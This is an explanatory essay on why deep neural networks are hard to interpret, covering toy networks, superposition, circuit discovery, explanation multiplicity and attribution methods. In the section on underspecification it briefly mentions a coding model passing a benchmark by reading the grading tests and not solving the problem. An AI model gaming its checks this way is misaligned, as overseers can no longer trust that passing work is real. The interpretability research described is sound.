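# The black-box problem in deep learning, and whether training can make internal representations more legible

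## What does it mean to call a neural network a black box?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers it multiplies by, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Deep learning uses networks with many successive stages of this arithmetic, and it is the technique behind current language models and image classifiers. People often call such networks black boxes, meaning that anyone can observe their inputs and outputs but their inner workings have no usable human description.

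The term "black box" is slightly misleading, because in one sense a neural network's contents are fully visible. Anyone who has the file can print every number in the network and, for any given input, every intermediate result on the way to the output. But the printout is of little use for understanding how the network works. A network with seven billion adjustable numbers would fill 1.4 million pages at five thousand numbers per page, and someone who read them all would still not know how the network distinguishes a joke from an insult.

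### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, found that people called systems such as spam filters, credit scoring and search engines opaque for three different reasons. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state keeps its algorithm to itself. The second is a lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code even when they have it. The third is machine learning itself, at the scale where it becomes useful, because the computation combines a huge number of quantities at once and human reasoning does not work that way.

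Disclosure cures secrecy, and education cures a lack of expertise. Neither does much about the mismatch between the computation and human reasoning, which is why the engineers who built a network, with full access to it and years of training, are often not much better placed than an outsider to say how it reaches its outputs. The black-box problem in deep learning is this mismatch. (Outsiders who study a commercial model may of course have the secrecy to deal with as well.)

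The machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi played down the black-box problem in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), arguing that scientists already carry a black box in their heads and trust it all the time. That is a reasonable point about trust, but researchers can do more with a network than with a brain. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations through experiments that intervene on them. They point out that a network's internal states, unlike a brain's, are readily available to observe and alter. An experimenter can run a network on the same input a thousand times and change a single number each time. Even with this access, large networks are still not easy to understand.

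### A network with six weights

The terms are easiest to learn from a very small network, such as one that receives two numbers and should return the gap between them, so that 5 and 2 give 3.

The network has three layers: two inputs, a middle layer with two units (A and B), and an output. Each of the six connections between layers has a weight, a number that multiplies the value passing along it. Unit A multiplies the first input by 1 and the second by −1, then adds the results. Unit B does the same with −1 and 1. Both units then replace any negative sum with zero. The output multiplies A and B by 1 each and adds them.

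For the inputs 5 and 2, unit A computes 5 − 2 = 3. Unit B computes −5 + 2 = −3, which becomes 0. The output is 3 + 0 = 3, which is correct. The values 3 and 0 are activations. Unlike the weights, they depend on the input. The pattern of activations, here the pair (3, 0), is the network's internal representation of the input.

Now suppose that training is still under way, and that the weight from A to the output stands at 0.5 instead of 1. The output for 5 and 2 is then 1.5. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is, and a common choice is the squared error: (1.5 − 3)² = 2.25. Gradient descent is the procedure that reduces it. For each weight, the procedure computes a slope, the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, one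 step looks like this:

| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to A | 1 | −7.5 | 1.075 |
| Second input to A | −1 | −3 | −0.97 |
| First input to B | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second input to B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A to output | 0.5 | −9 | 0.59 |
| B to output | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output rises to about 2.03 and the loss falls to about 0.95, so the step worked. The weights in the first two rows already had the values a person would have picked, but gradient descent changed them anyway because doing so also reduced the error. The calculation uses only the slope of the loss and takes no account of whether the resulting numbers make sense to a reader. Training a large network repeats the same kind of step many thousands of times, adjusting billions of weights.

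A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. The "before" and "after" columns show two checkpoints of this network.

Researchers use a few more terms for what they look for inside a network and how they look for it. The finished version, in which all six weights are 1 or −1, can illustrate these terms.

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes. Unit A encodes whether the first number is larger, and by how much. In bigger networks, single units seldom correspond to one clear property. A feature is often a direction in activation space instead, which is a fixed combination of many units' activations. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than its activation space has dimensions.

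A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out one identifiable computation. Whenever the first number in a pair is larger, unit A and its three connections perform the entire computation.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations. A probe on A and B could easily identify which of the two inputs was larger. Its success would show that the activations contain this information, but not whether the rest of the network uses it.

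An experimenter can answer more of that question by ablation, which means removing or freezing a component and seeing what the model can no longer do. With A frozen at zero, the network returns 0 for the pair 5 and 2, though it still gets 2 and 5 right. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) give a similar example in *Toward Transparent AI*, where removing a neuron that robustly and uniquely detects dogs should make an image classifier worse at recognizing them.

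### What would count as opening the box

Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method as any process that characterises a system's computations in terms humans can understand. This definition is sensible for a survey, but it gives no test for when a system has been understood. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) criticises most of the field for defining interpretability informally, and cites two stricter ideas from earlier work. One requires that a human be able to simulate the model's entire decision-making process in their head, and the other that a user be able to predict the model's results correctly and efficiently.

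A person can fully simulate a network with six weights in their head, but not one with billions. Prediction is a more promising standard, provided that it covers more than ordinary outputs. Legibility is therefore how easily and accurately a person can recover, from a model's internals, a description that predicts its behaviour on new inputs and under interventions. If accuracy alone were enough, every network would be perfectly legible, because anyone with unlimited patience and paper can work through its arithmetic by hand and get every output right.

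The definition also mentions a person, so legibility depends partly on the reader. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) argues that some properties of interpretability are purely formal, and that researchers can check these without human subjects once they have fixed their premises. User studies, however, could in principle disprove a claim that a human can correctly predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs, or intervene on it.

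One way to measure legibility in practice is to find the circuit for a task and see how big it is. In a common procedure that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers start from the whole network and work backwards from the output, replacing the signal on one connection at a time with a reference value. They discard every connection whose replacement changes the score on the task by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit, and a smaller circuit gives a person less to read. The circuit's size depends on both the threshold and the task. In the toy network, the circuit has three weights if the first number is always larger and six if it is not.

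Another way is to ask people to predict what the model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how accurately someone who has a model's explanations can predict its outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the input, the explanation and the output, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. *Actionable Interpretability* gives a more exact criterion. A person can translate the input into human terms ("these numbers are three apart") and predict the answer from there, or run the model and translate its output into human terms. The person can predict the model if both methods give the same answer.

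Human subjects are slow, so researchers increasingly use language models as simulators instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a simulator can bypass the explanation by working out the answer from the input alone, and so score well however bad the explanation is.

The remaining test is intervention: the description should allow an experimenter to forecast what happens when somebody tampers with the inside. Barez and colleagues give the standard measure of such an effect, for a component S and an input x:

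effect of S = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S's activation replaced)

M is any score computed from the output, and the replacement may be zero, an average value or an activation from a different input. Suppose M is the output itself and the replacement is zero. For the input 5 and 2, the effect of unit A is 3 − 0 = 3 and the effect of unit B is 3 − 3 = 0. A person who understands the network can predict both effects before running it.

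These tests can disagree, as the toy network shows. Somebody who had seen only its outputs might conclude that it finds the larger number, finds the smaller number and subtracts. That description predicts the output correctly for any pair of numbers, but it is wrong about how the network computes it. If one middle unit held the 5 and the other held the 2, removing the unit with the 2 should leave an output of 5. In fact, the output is 0 without unit A and 3 without unit B. The description passes the prediction test but fails the intervention test, so it is plausible without being faithful. A faithful explanation describes the computation the model actually performed, though usage of the term varies. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes faithfulness as consistency with the model's decision process, but also notes that simulatability can count as a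 special case of it, in which humans or language models do the predicting. The paper concentrates on simulatability as a way to capture how useful an explanation is, which is fine as long as nobody treats usefulness as evidence about mechanism.

A circuit can also become smaller without becoming easier to read. Räuker and colleagues review methods that set most of a network's weights to zero, which makes the relationships between neurons much simpler to analyse. But one study they cite found that individual neurons in networks pruned this way were no easier to interpret.

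A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when corrupted signals replace everything outside it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. The remainder may well include the unusual cases that matter most to safety engineers. A claim that one model is "more interpretable" than another therefore means little unless its author specifies which test the model passed.

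Barez and colleagues allow that networks may use concepts for which humans have no words. Such a concept could be a stable, reusable part of the computation even if no one could describe it. No choice of test can remove this possibility.

### The swerve, the grass and the training drives

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee. According to Scientific American, he would drive for a few minutes while the computer recorded the camera's view and his responses, then let the computer steer. This went well until the vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. After extensive tests with different images, he found that the network had been using grassy roadsides to judge the road's direction, and the appearance of the bridge had disrupted its steering.

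One could want an explanation of a single decision, such as the swerve. Much of the practical demand is for explanations of this kind. In many countries a bank that refuses a loan must say why, and the applicant wants a reason specific to their own application. Attribution methods serve this purpose by scoring how much each part of an input influenced the output.

The network encoded the edge of the grass and steered by it. This is a fact about its internal representations, and it holds on every drive. It is also more useful than an explanation of the swerve alone, because it lets an engineer anticipate trouble on other roads without grass verges before anyone drives on them. Pomerleau discovered it by testing the network from outside, but that won't always work. Two models with identical outputs can run on very different computations, as Barez and colleagues note, and then only examining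 their internals will tell them apart.

Neither explanation accounts for why training produced a network that steered by grass. Presumably grass lined the roads on which Pomerleau trained it, so following the grass gave the same answer as following the road, and the loss could not distinguish the two. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI should put this question first. They grant that knowing why a model produced one output is useful for product assurance or legal compliance, but regard it as scientifically limited. They argue that a trained model is a snapshot of a process, and that an account of the process can apply to any model it produces rather than to a single set of weights.

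They propose three practical signs of progress: predicting a model's properties before its training run ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and eventually designing training that reliably produces the properties people want. They add that success at any of these would not prove understanding, since one can predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what causes it.

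A network's computation can be easy to understand even when its training history is not. Anyone can see what the six-weight network computes, but its final weights do not show which pairs of numbers it trained on, or in what order, because many different sequences of examples could have led to the same six values. A researcher would need the training data and the earlier checkpoints to recover any of that history.

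## Why do trained networks resist explanation?

Many training histories can lead to the same weights, and networks trained on the same examples can work in quite different ways. The loss scores only outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score even if their internal workings differ.

### The loss leaves the mechanism open

The six-weight network finds the gap between two numbers, and another network can do the same job differently. In the second network, unit A still computes the first number minus the second and replaces a negative result with zero. Unit B computes the second number minus the first, plus 10. The output is twice A, plus B, minus 10. For 5 and 2, A is 3 and B is 7, so the output is 6 + 7 − 10 = 3. For 2 and 5, A is 0 and B is 13, so the output is again 3.

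This network is right for every pair of numbers between 0 and 10. If all the training pairs came from that range, both networks would have zero loss, and gradient descent would not change either one. The two can give different outputs when someone alters a unit or uses numbers outside that range. With unit A frozen at zero, the original returns 0 for the pair 5 and 2, while the new one returns −3. With both networks intact, the original returns 15 for 20 and 5, which is correct, but the new one returns 20 because its unit B has hit zero.

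The training objective does not determine how a network should solve its task, a problem researchers call underspecification. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace it to backpropagation, the method that computes gradients by passing the error backwards through the layers. The error signal pushes a representation only in directions that locally reduce the error, so if two features reduce it equally, training does not favor either. In one of their examples, a coding model can pass a benchmark either by solving the problem or by reading the tests that will grade it, and both may earn the same reward. Pomerleau's grass-following network is probably another example.

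The solution a network learns can depend on chance. Training usually starts from random weights, and Biderman and colleagues cite work in which networks that differed only in the random seed generalised differently and had different internal mechanisms. These differences appeared near the threshold at which an ability emerges.

Underspecification means that nobody can infer a network's mechanism from its task, however well they understand the task. Training might still happen to find a solution that is easy to follow.

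### Why one neuron need not mean one thing

Suppose a hidden layer holds two numbers, p and f, where p is 1 if a word is plural and f is 1 if it is French. Someone who looked at either number would soon work out what it stood for. Now suppose the layer holds p + f and p − f instead. The next layer can recover p by adding the two numbers and halving, and f by subtracting and halving. The network's outputs are the same for every word, but each number now depends on both properties.

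The general version of this appears in Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If h is the list of activations and V is the matrix of weights that reads it, then for any invertible matrix M

Vh = (VM⁻¹)(Mh)

One can therefore scramble the activations with M and unscramble them in the next set of weights without changing the function. There are infinitely many choices of M, and each is a change of basis, meaning a change in the axes used to describe the activations.

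In some parts of a network, but not all, an individual number has no special status, though directions can still carry meaning. This is true of word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. In a well-known example, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a result near the embedding of "queen". It is also true of the residual stream of a transformer (the design behind current language models), a running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

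A network can no longer mix properties freely across axes when a layer replaces negative values with zero. Suppose one axis holds p + f and another holds p − f, where p is 1 for plural words, f is 1 for French words, and each is otherwise 0. For a French singular word, the two values are 1 and −1. The threshold turns the −1 into 0, so the next layer wrongly recovers one half for both properties. A threshold like this makes the individual axes different from other directions, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for such axes. It also favors features that line up with neurons.

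Individual neurons often don't correspond to single features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) discusses a neuron in an image model that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues found that some neurons in image models did match clean features, such as curves of a particular orientation, but that this seemed rare in large language models. But Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, argues in an essay cited by *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) that many individual neurons in language models are already interpretable.

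### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration of it in 2022, using networks small enough to understand completely, though they acknowledge that others had speculated about it earlier.

Their toy network receives a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list h, and then rebuilds the original:

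h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W is the direction that the network assigns to one feature, and b is a list of constants that shift the readings up or down. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, weighted by each feature's importance.

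With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon is simple enough to check by hand. Draw five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart, and number them in order. When several features are on, the activation is the sum of their arrows. To read a feature, measure how far the activation reaches along that feature's arrow, subtract 0.309, and replace a negative result with zero. The figure 0.309 is the overlap between neighbouring arrows (the cosine of 72 degrees). Arrows that are not neighbours have an overlap of −0.809. If every feature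 is either on (1) or off (0), the readings are as follows:

| Features on | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is on, its reading is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 and the others are 0. A later layer could restore its full strength by multiplying by about 1.45. When features 1 and 3 are both on, the readings are badly wrong. The reading of feature 1 is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309, which is negative and becomes 0, as does the reading of feature 3. Feature 2 is off, but it lies between them and picks up 0.309 from each, so its reading after the subtraction is 0.309. When all five features are on, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

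This looks like a terrible way to store information, but its cost depends on how often features coincide. The alternative is to give two features an axis each and guess the average value for the other three. If the five features are equally important and switch on independently, the average squared error per input, summed over all five, is:

| How often each feature is on | Two stored, three guessed | Pentagon |
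|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| 10% of inputs | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 1% of inputs | 0.030 | 0.006 |

When each feature is active in 1 per cent of inputs, two or more are active together in only about one input in a thousand, and the pentagon has roughly a fifth of the error. Gradient descent reduces the loss, so it tends to find arrangements like this when features are rare.

The threshold is essential. For a version of the network without it, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that the loss behaves like

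L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its arrow. The sum on the left falls as the network represents more features. The sum on the right, which they call interference, grows whenever two arrows overlap, and it outweighs the benefit of storing more features than there are dimensions. Adding the threshold changes the interference term. When only one feature is active, at full strength, it becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². A negative overlap then costs nothing, and a negative b wipes out small positive overlaps, which is the job that subtracting 0.309 does in the pentagon. As features become rarer, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss, so the errors from coincidences matter less and less.

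A space with n dimensions can hold only n exactly perpendicular arrows, but the number of nearly perpendicular arrows it can hold grows exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of dimensions can therefore hold a great many features with overlaps far smaller than 0.309.

The pentagon is hard for a person to interpret. If the first neuron lies along arrow 1, it responds positively to features 1, 2 and 5 and negatively to 3 and 4, so it is polysemantic. Knowing all five arrows helps but isn't always enough. When features 1 and 3 are both on, their arrows add up to 0.618 times the arrow of feature 2, which is the same activation that feature 2 produces alone at that strength. Nobody could tell these two cases apart from the activations, even in principle, without knowing which is more common in the data. In real networks, researchers also have to estimate the arrows, for instance with sparse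 autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a much larger set of candidate features.

Networks can use superposition for computation as well as storage. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of several inputs in superposition, using circuits that shared neurons. The gap between two numbers is the absolute value of their difference, so this is like packing several copies of the six-weight network into fewer units than they would need separately. The researchers hypothesise that real networks are, in some sense, noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones.

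*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But the training loss has no term for whether a feature is safety-critical. If a dangerous behaviour is rare in training and contributes little to the loss, its features are, on this theory, among the most likely to overlap with others.

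It is uncertain how far the toy-network results carry over to large models. The toy networks took known features as input, whereas nobody has a true list of the features in a language model. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise to real networks. Three years later, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) still described superposition as a hypothesised cause of unreadable neurons. The toy work shows that gradient descent can produce superposition and gives a good reason why it would, but it does not show how much superposition contributes to the difficulty of interpreting large models.

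### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, somebody would still have to find the ones that matter for a given behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how the work of finding them grows with network size in multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks of the same general type as the six-weight one.

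A typical problem in their paper is to find a set of neurons, no larger than a given limit, that produces the network's output for one input when all the other neurons are set to zero. Checking a proposed set is easy, because you only have to run it. But a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means nobody has an algorithm that solves it quickly and correctly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult. Restricting the search to shallow networks or accepting a circuit close to the smallest possible size does not remove the difficulty. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes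 the output is also NP-hard.

Some questions are tractable. An algorithm can quickly find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. It can also find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable, but may also contain any number of useless ones. The full network works and the empty one does not, so removing neurons one by one in a fixed order must break the behaviour at some point. The algorithm can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range it searches.

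Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare how many checks it takes to find different kinds of circuit. For a quasi-minimal circuit, the number grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so a thousand components need about ten checks. For a circuit in which every single component is indispensable, their exhaustive method needs a number proportional to the square of the network's size, or on the order of a million checks for the same network. Each check also requires more computation than sampling, because they use verification software to prove that a circuit agrees with the network across a whole continuous region of inputs. In tests on standard vision models from the verification literature, they found that even tiny changes to the input could break circuits that had passed ordinary sampling tests. The proofs are a real advance in rigour, but the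 networks tested are far simpler than a large language model.

The hardness results have limits too. They assume that the circuit must match the output exactly, and some of the proofs use networks with binary inputs and outputs. More importantly, they are worst-case results, which rule out a fast method that works for every possible network, including networks that no training run would produce. They don't show whether a particular network is hard to analyze, and the six-weight network obviously isn't. Engineers routinely solve large instances of other NP-complete problems. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the single-input version of circuit finding into the best-studied of these, Boolean satisfiability, and use existing solvers.

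They nevertheless defend worst-case analysis as the right place to start when so little is known about the structure of trained networks. That structure might make the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They note that the usual procedure, removing one component at a time, is fast and therefore unlikely to solve the hard problems, but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why circuits often look right on the test inputs, then fail on others or turn out to contain unnecessary components. The explanation is plausible, though discovery methods could also produce bad circuits for more mundane reasons. Anyone who claims to have the smallest circuit for a behaviour in a large network probably hasn't proved it.

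### Several explanations can pass the same tests

More than one circuit may reproduce a network's output, so finding one does not settle how the network computes it. Hadad and colleagues give a small example with two binary inputs and six internal nodes. The output is 1 if an odd number of the nodes are 1, and it always equals the second input. One node copies the second input, so it reproduces the output on its own. Another circuit also reproduces the output by combining a node that copies the first input with a node that detects whether the inputs differ. Neither of these two nodes is enough without the other. Both circuits are correct and have no unnecessary parts, yet they describe different computations.

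*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes how Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem systematically by training small networks on toy tasks, where they could list and test every candidate explanation. Several circuits usually reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit usually had several interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that some networks matched more than one high-level algorithm under causal tests, and that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. The explanations met the field's own criteria, so careless use of those criteria did not cause the problem.

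One response is to prefer the smallest circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why that can fail. Suppose two nodes, A and B, each copy the same input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone reproduces the output, and the two circuits are equally small, so size gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

A better test, however, can tell these explanations apart. Setting A to 0 in the full network while the input is 1 leaves the output at 1, because B is still working. If A did everything, the output would be 0, so that explanation fails. "B does everything" fails in the same way when B is set to 0. Only the circuit containing both nodes is consistent with both results. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from weak tests, and more interventions can remove it. It is unclear whether they can remove all of it in a large network, because there are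 so many interventions to try.

Similar ambiguity appears in real language models, but researchers disagree about how serious it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from the openly released Pythia family. It kept the task the same, varied the statistics of the inputs, and found circuits that had different components but were functionally interchangeable. This suggests that the multiplicity is fairly harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make when looking for a circuit, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The two findings are compatible because one study varied the data and the other varied the method. But the second is worrying for anyone who wants to file a circuit with a regulator as the explanation of a model's behaviour, since another competent analyst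 might have found a different circuit.

The ambiguity may also vary from answer to answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones. If this result holds up, explanations are least reliable for low-confidence answers, which people may most want explained.

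### Does scale make matters worse?

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow and develop reasoning that nobody can yet trace. The growth in the number of valid explanations that Méloux and colleagues found is consistent with this warning, although they studied only small networks.

Fel and colleagues are more hopeful. Citing several earlier studies, they argue that larger models encode abstract concepts in representations that are easier to read and more robust across contexts, so scale could help interpretability. Elhage and colleagues seem to share some of this hope, since their working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

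Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different tasks. Reading one chosen concept with a probe may well get easier as models grow and their representations become cleaner, while accounting for everything else the model computes may get harder. The hopeful evidence is also biased towards concepts people already have in mind, since somebody has to think of a concept before training a probe for it.

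Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, which followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the high-level mechanisms stayed consistent. This suggests that some of what people learn from a small model will carry over to a larger one. Biderman and colleagues add that most circuit studies examine a single model, and often a single checkpoint, so for most known circuits nobody has checked whether the same is true. Gao and colleagues trained language models to have almost all their weights at zero and found that, with the number of nonzero weights held fixed, larger models were both more capable and easier to interpret. But keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, and frontier models are far larger than that.

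## What does an explanation of a decision leave out?

A rejected loan applicant who wants a reason doesn't need to know which circuits in the network produced the decision. Methods that supply such reasons take much less work than finding circuits, and many only require running the model. But they reveal little about how the network works, and some are designed to leave that out.

### How attribution methods assign credit

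Gradient saliency uses the same calculus as training, but takes the slope of the output with respect to each input instead of each weight. For the finished six-weight network and the inputs 5 and 2, the slopes are 1 and −1, so the output rises with the first number and falls with the second. For an image, every pixel has a slope, and people usually display the slopes as a picture called a saliency map.

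A slope only describes the effect of tiny changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient saliency gives x no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x′ (a black image, for example) to the actual input x:

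IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Every input starts at its baseline value, and the inputs then switch to their actual values one at a time. An input's credit is the change in the output when it switches, averaged over every possible order:

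φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here N is the set of all n inputs, S is a set of inputs without i, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S switch before i does. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, so tools such as SHAP approximate the sum.

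A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network near one input. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, builds one by making many altered copies of the input, running the network on each, and fitting the surrogate (often a weighted sum of a few input features) to the results. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit, and the surrogate's weights serve as the explanation.

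These methods can disagree even about a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley values are one half each, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have switched from the baseline to their actual values. The researchers call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

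### Two networks with the same explanation

Suppose a network should return 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the logical operation AND. One way to compute it is min(x₁, x₂), which a network can implement as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Another is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Each has a single ReLU unit, but the units respond to different things:

| Inputs | Unit in the min network | Unit in the sum network | Output of both |
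|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The unit in the min network detects that the first input is on and the second is off, and the network uses it to cancel a wrong answer. The unit in the sum network detects that both inputs are on.

To get the Shapley values for the inputs 1 and 1, start with both at 0. Whichever input switches first leaves the output at 0, and the other then raises it to 1. Each input goes first in half of the orders, so

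φ₁ = φ₂ = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½

The calculation uses only the four outputs in the table, so it gives the same values for both networks. The same is true of any method that uses only inputs and outputs, because these are identical for the two networks. An experimenter who can change the networks internally could tell them apart by freezing each one's unit at zero. The min network would still return the correct answer for 1 and 1 but fail for 1 and 0, while the sum network would fail only for 1 and 1.

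The two networks agree when each input is 0 or 1. For 0.5 and 0.5, the min network returns 0.5 and the sum network returns 0, so a method that tries values in between could distinguish them. But x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) also computes the minimum, so it matches the min network for every pair of numbers. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 3, the ReLU unit outputs 0 in the min network and 2 in this version, although in both networks the slope of the output is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂.

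Sundararajan and colleagues treat this as a virtue. They require an attribution method to give identical results for any two networks that compute the same function, a property they call implementation invariance. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) argues that without this property, attributions might encode unimportant aspects of a model's structure. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP has the property, and so does SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the input. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through the layers, do not have it.

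Implementation invariance is a sensible requirement when explaining a decision to a loan applicant. If two models would treat every possible applicant identically, it would be odd to give different reasons for a refusal depending on which model was used. But the "unimportant aspects" that such an explanation leaves out include how the network computes its answer, which is what some people want to know.

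Attributions can be a poor guide even to a model's outward behaviour. Suppose one lender's model refuses applicants who have both heavy debt and a short credit history, while another's refuses anyone who has either. Under both models, an applicant with both problems gets Shapley values of one half for the debt and one half for the history, measured against an applicant with neither. Yet paying off the debt would get them a loan from the first lender but not the second.

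*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. It covers methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result shows only that this can happen, so attributions may still be informative about many actual models. The paper recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In the loan example, one extra run of each model, with the debt removed, is enough.

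### What happened when researchers scrambled the network

A method that uses the network's internals can in principle distinguish the min network from the sum network, but its results may still not reflect what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether they do for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

To test saliency maps, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. This network has learned nothing about what the images show, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

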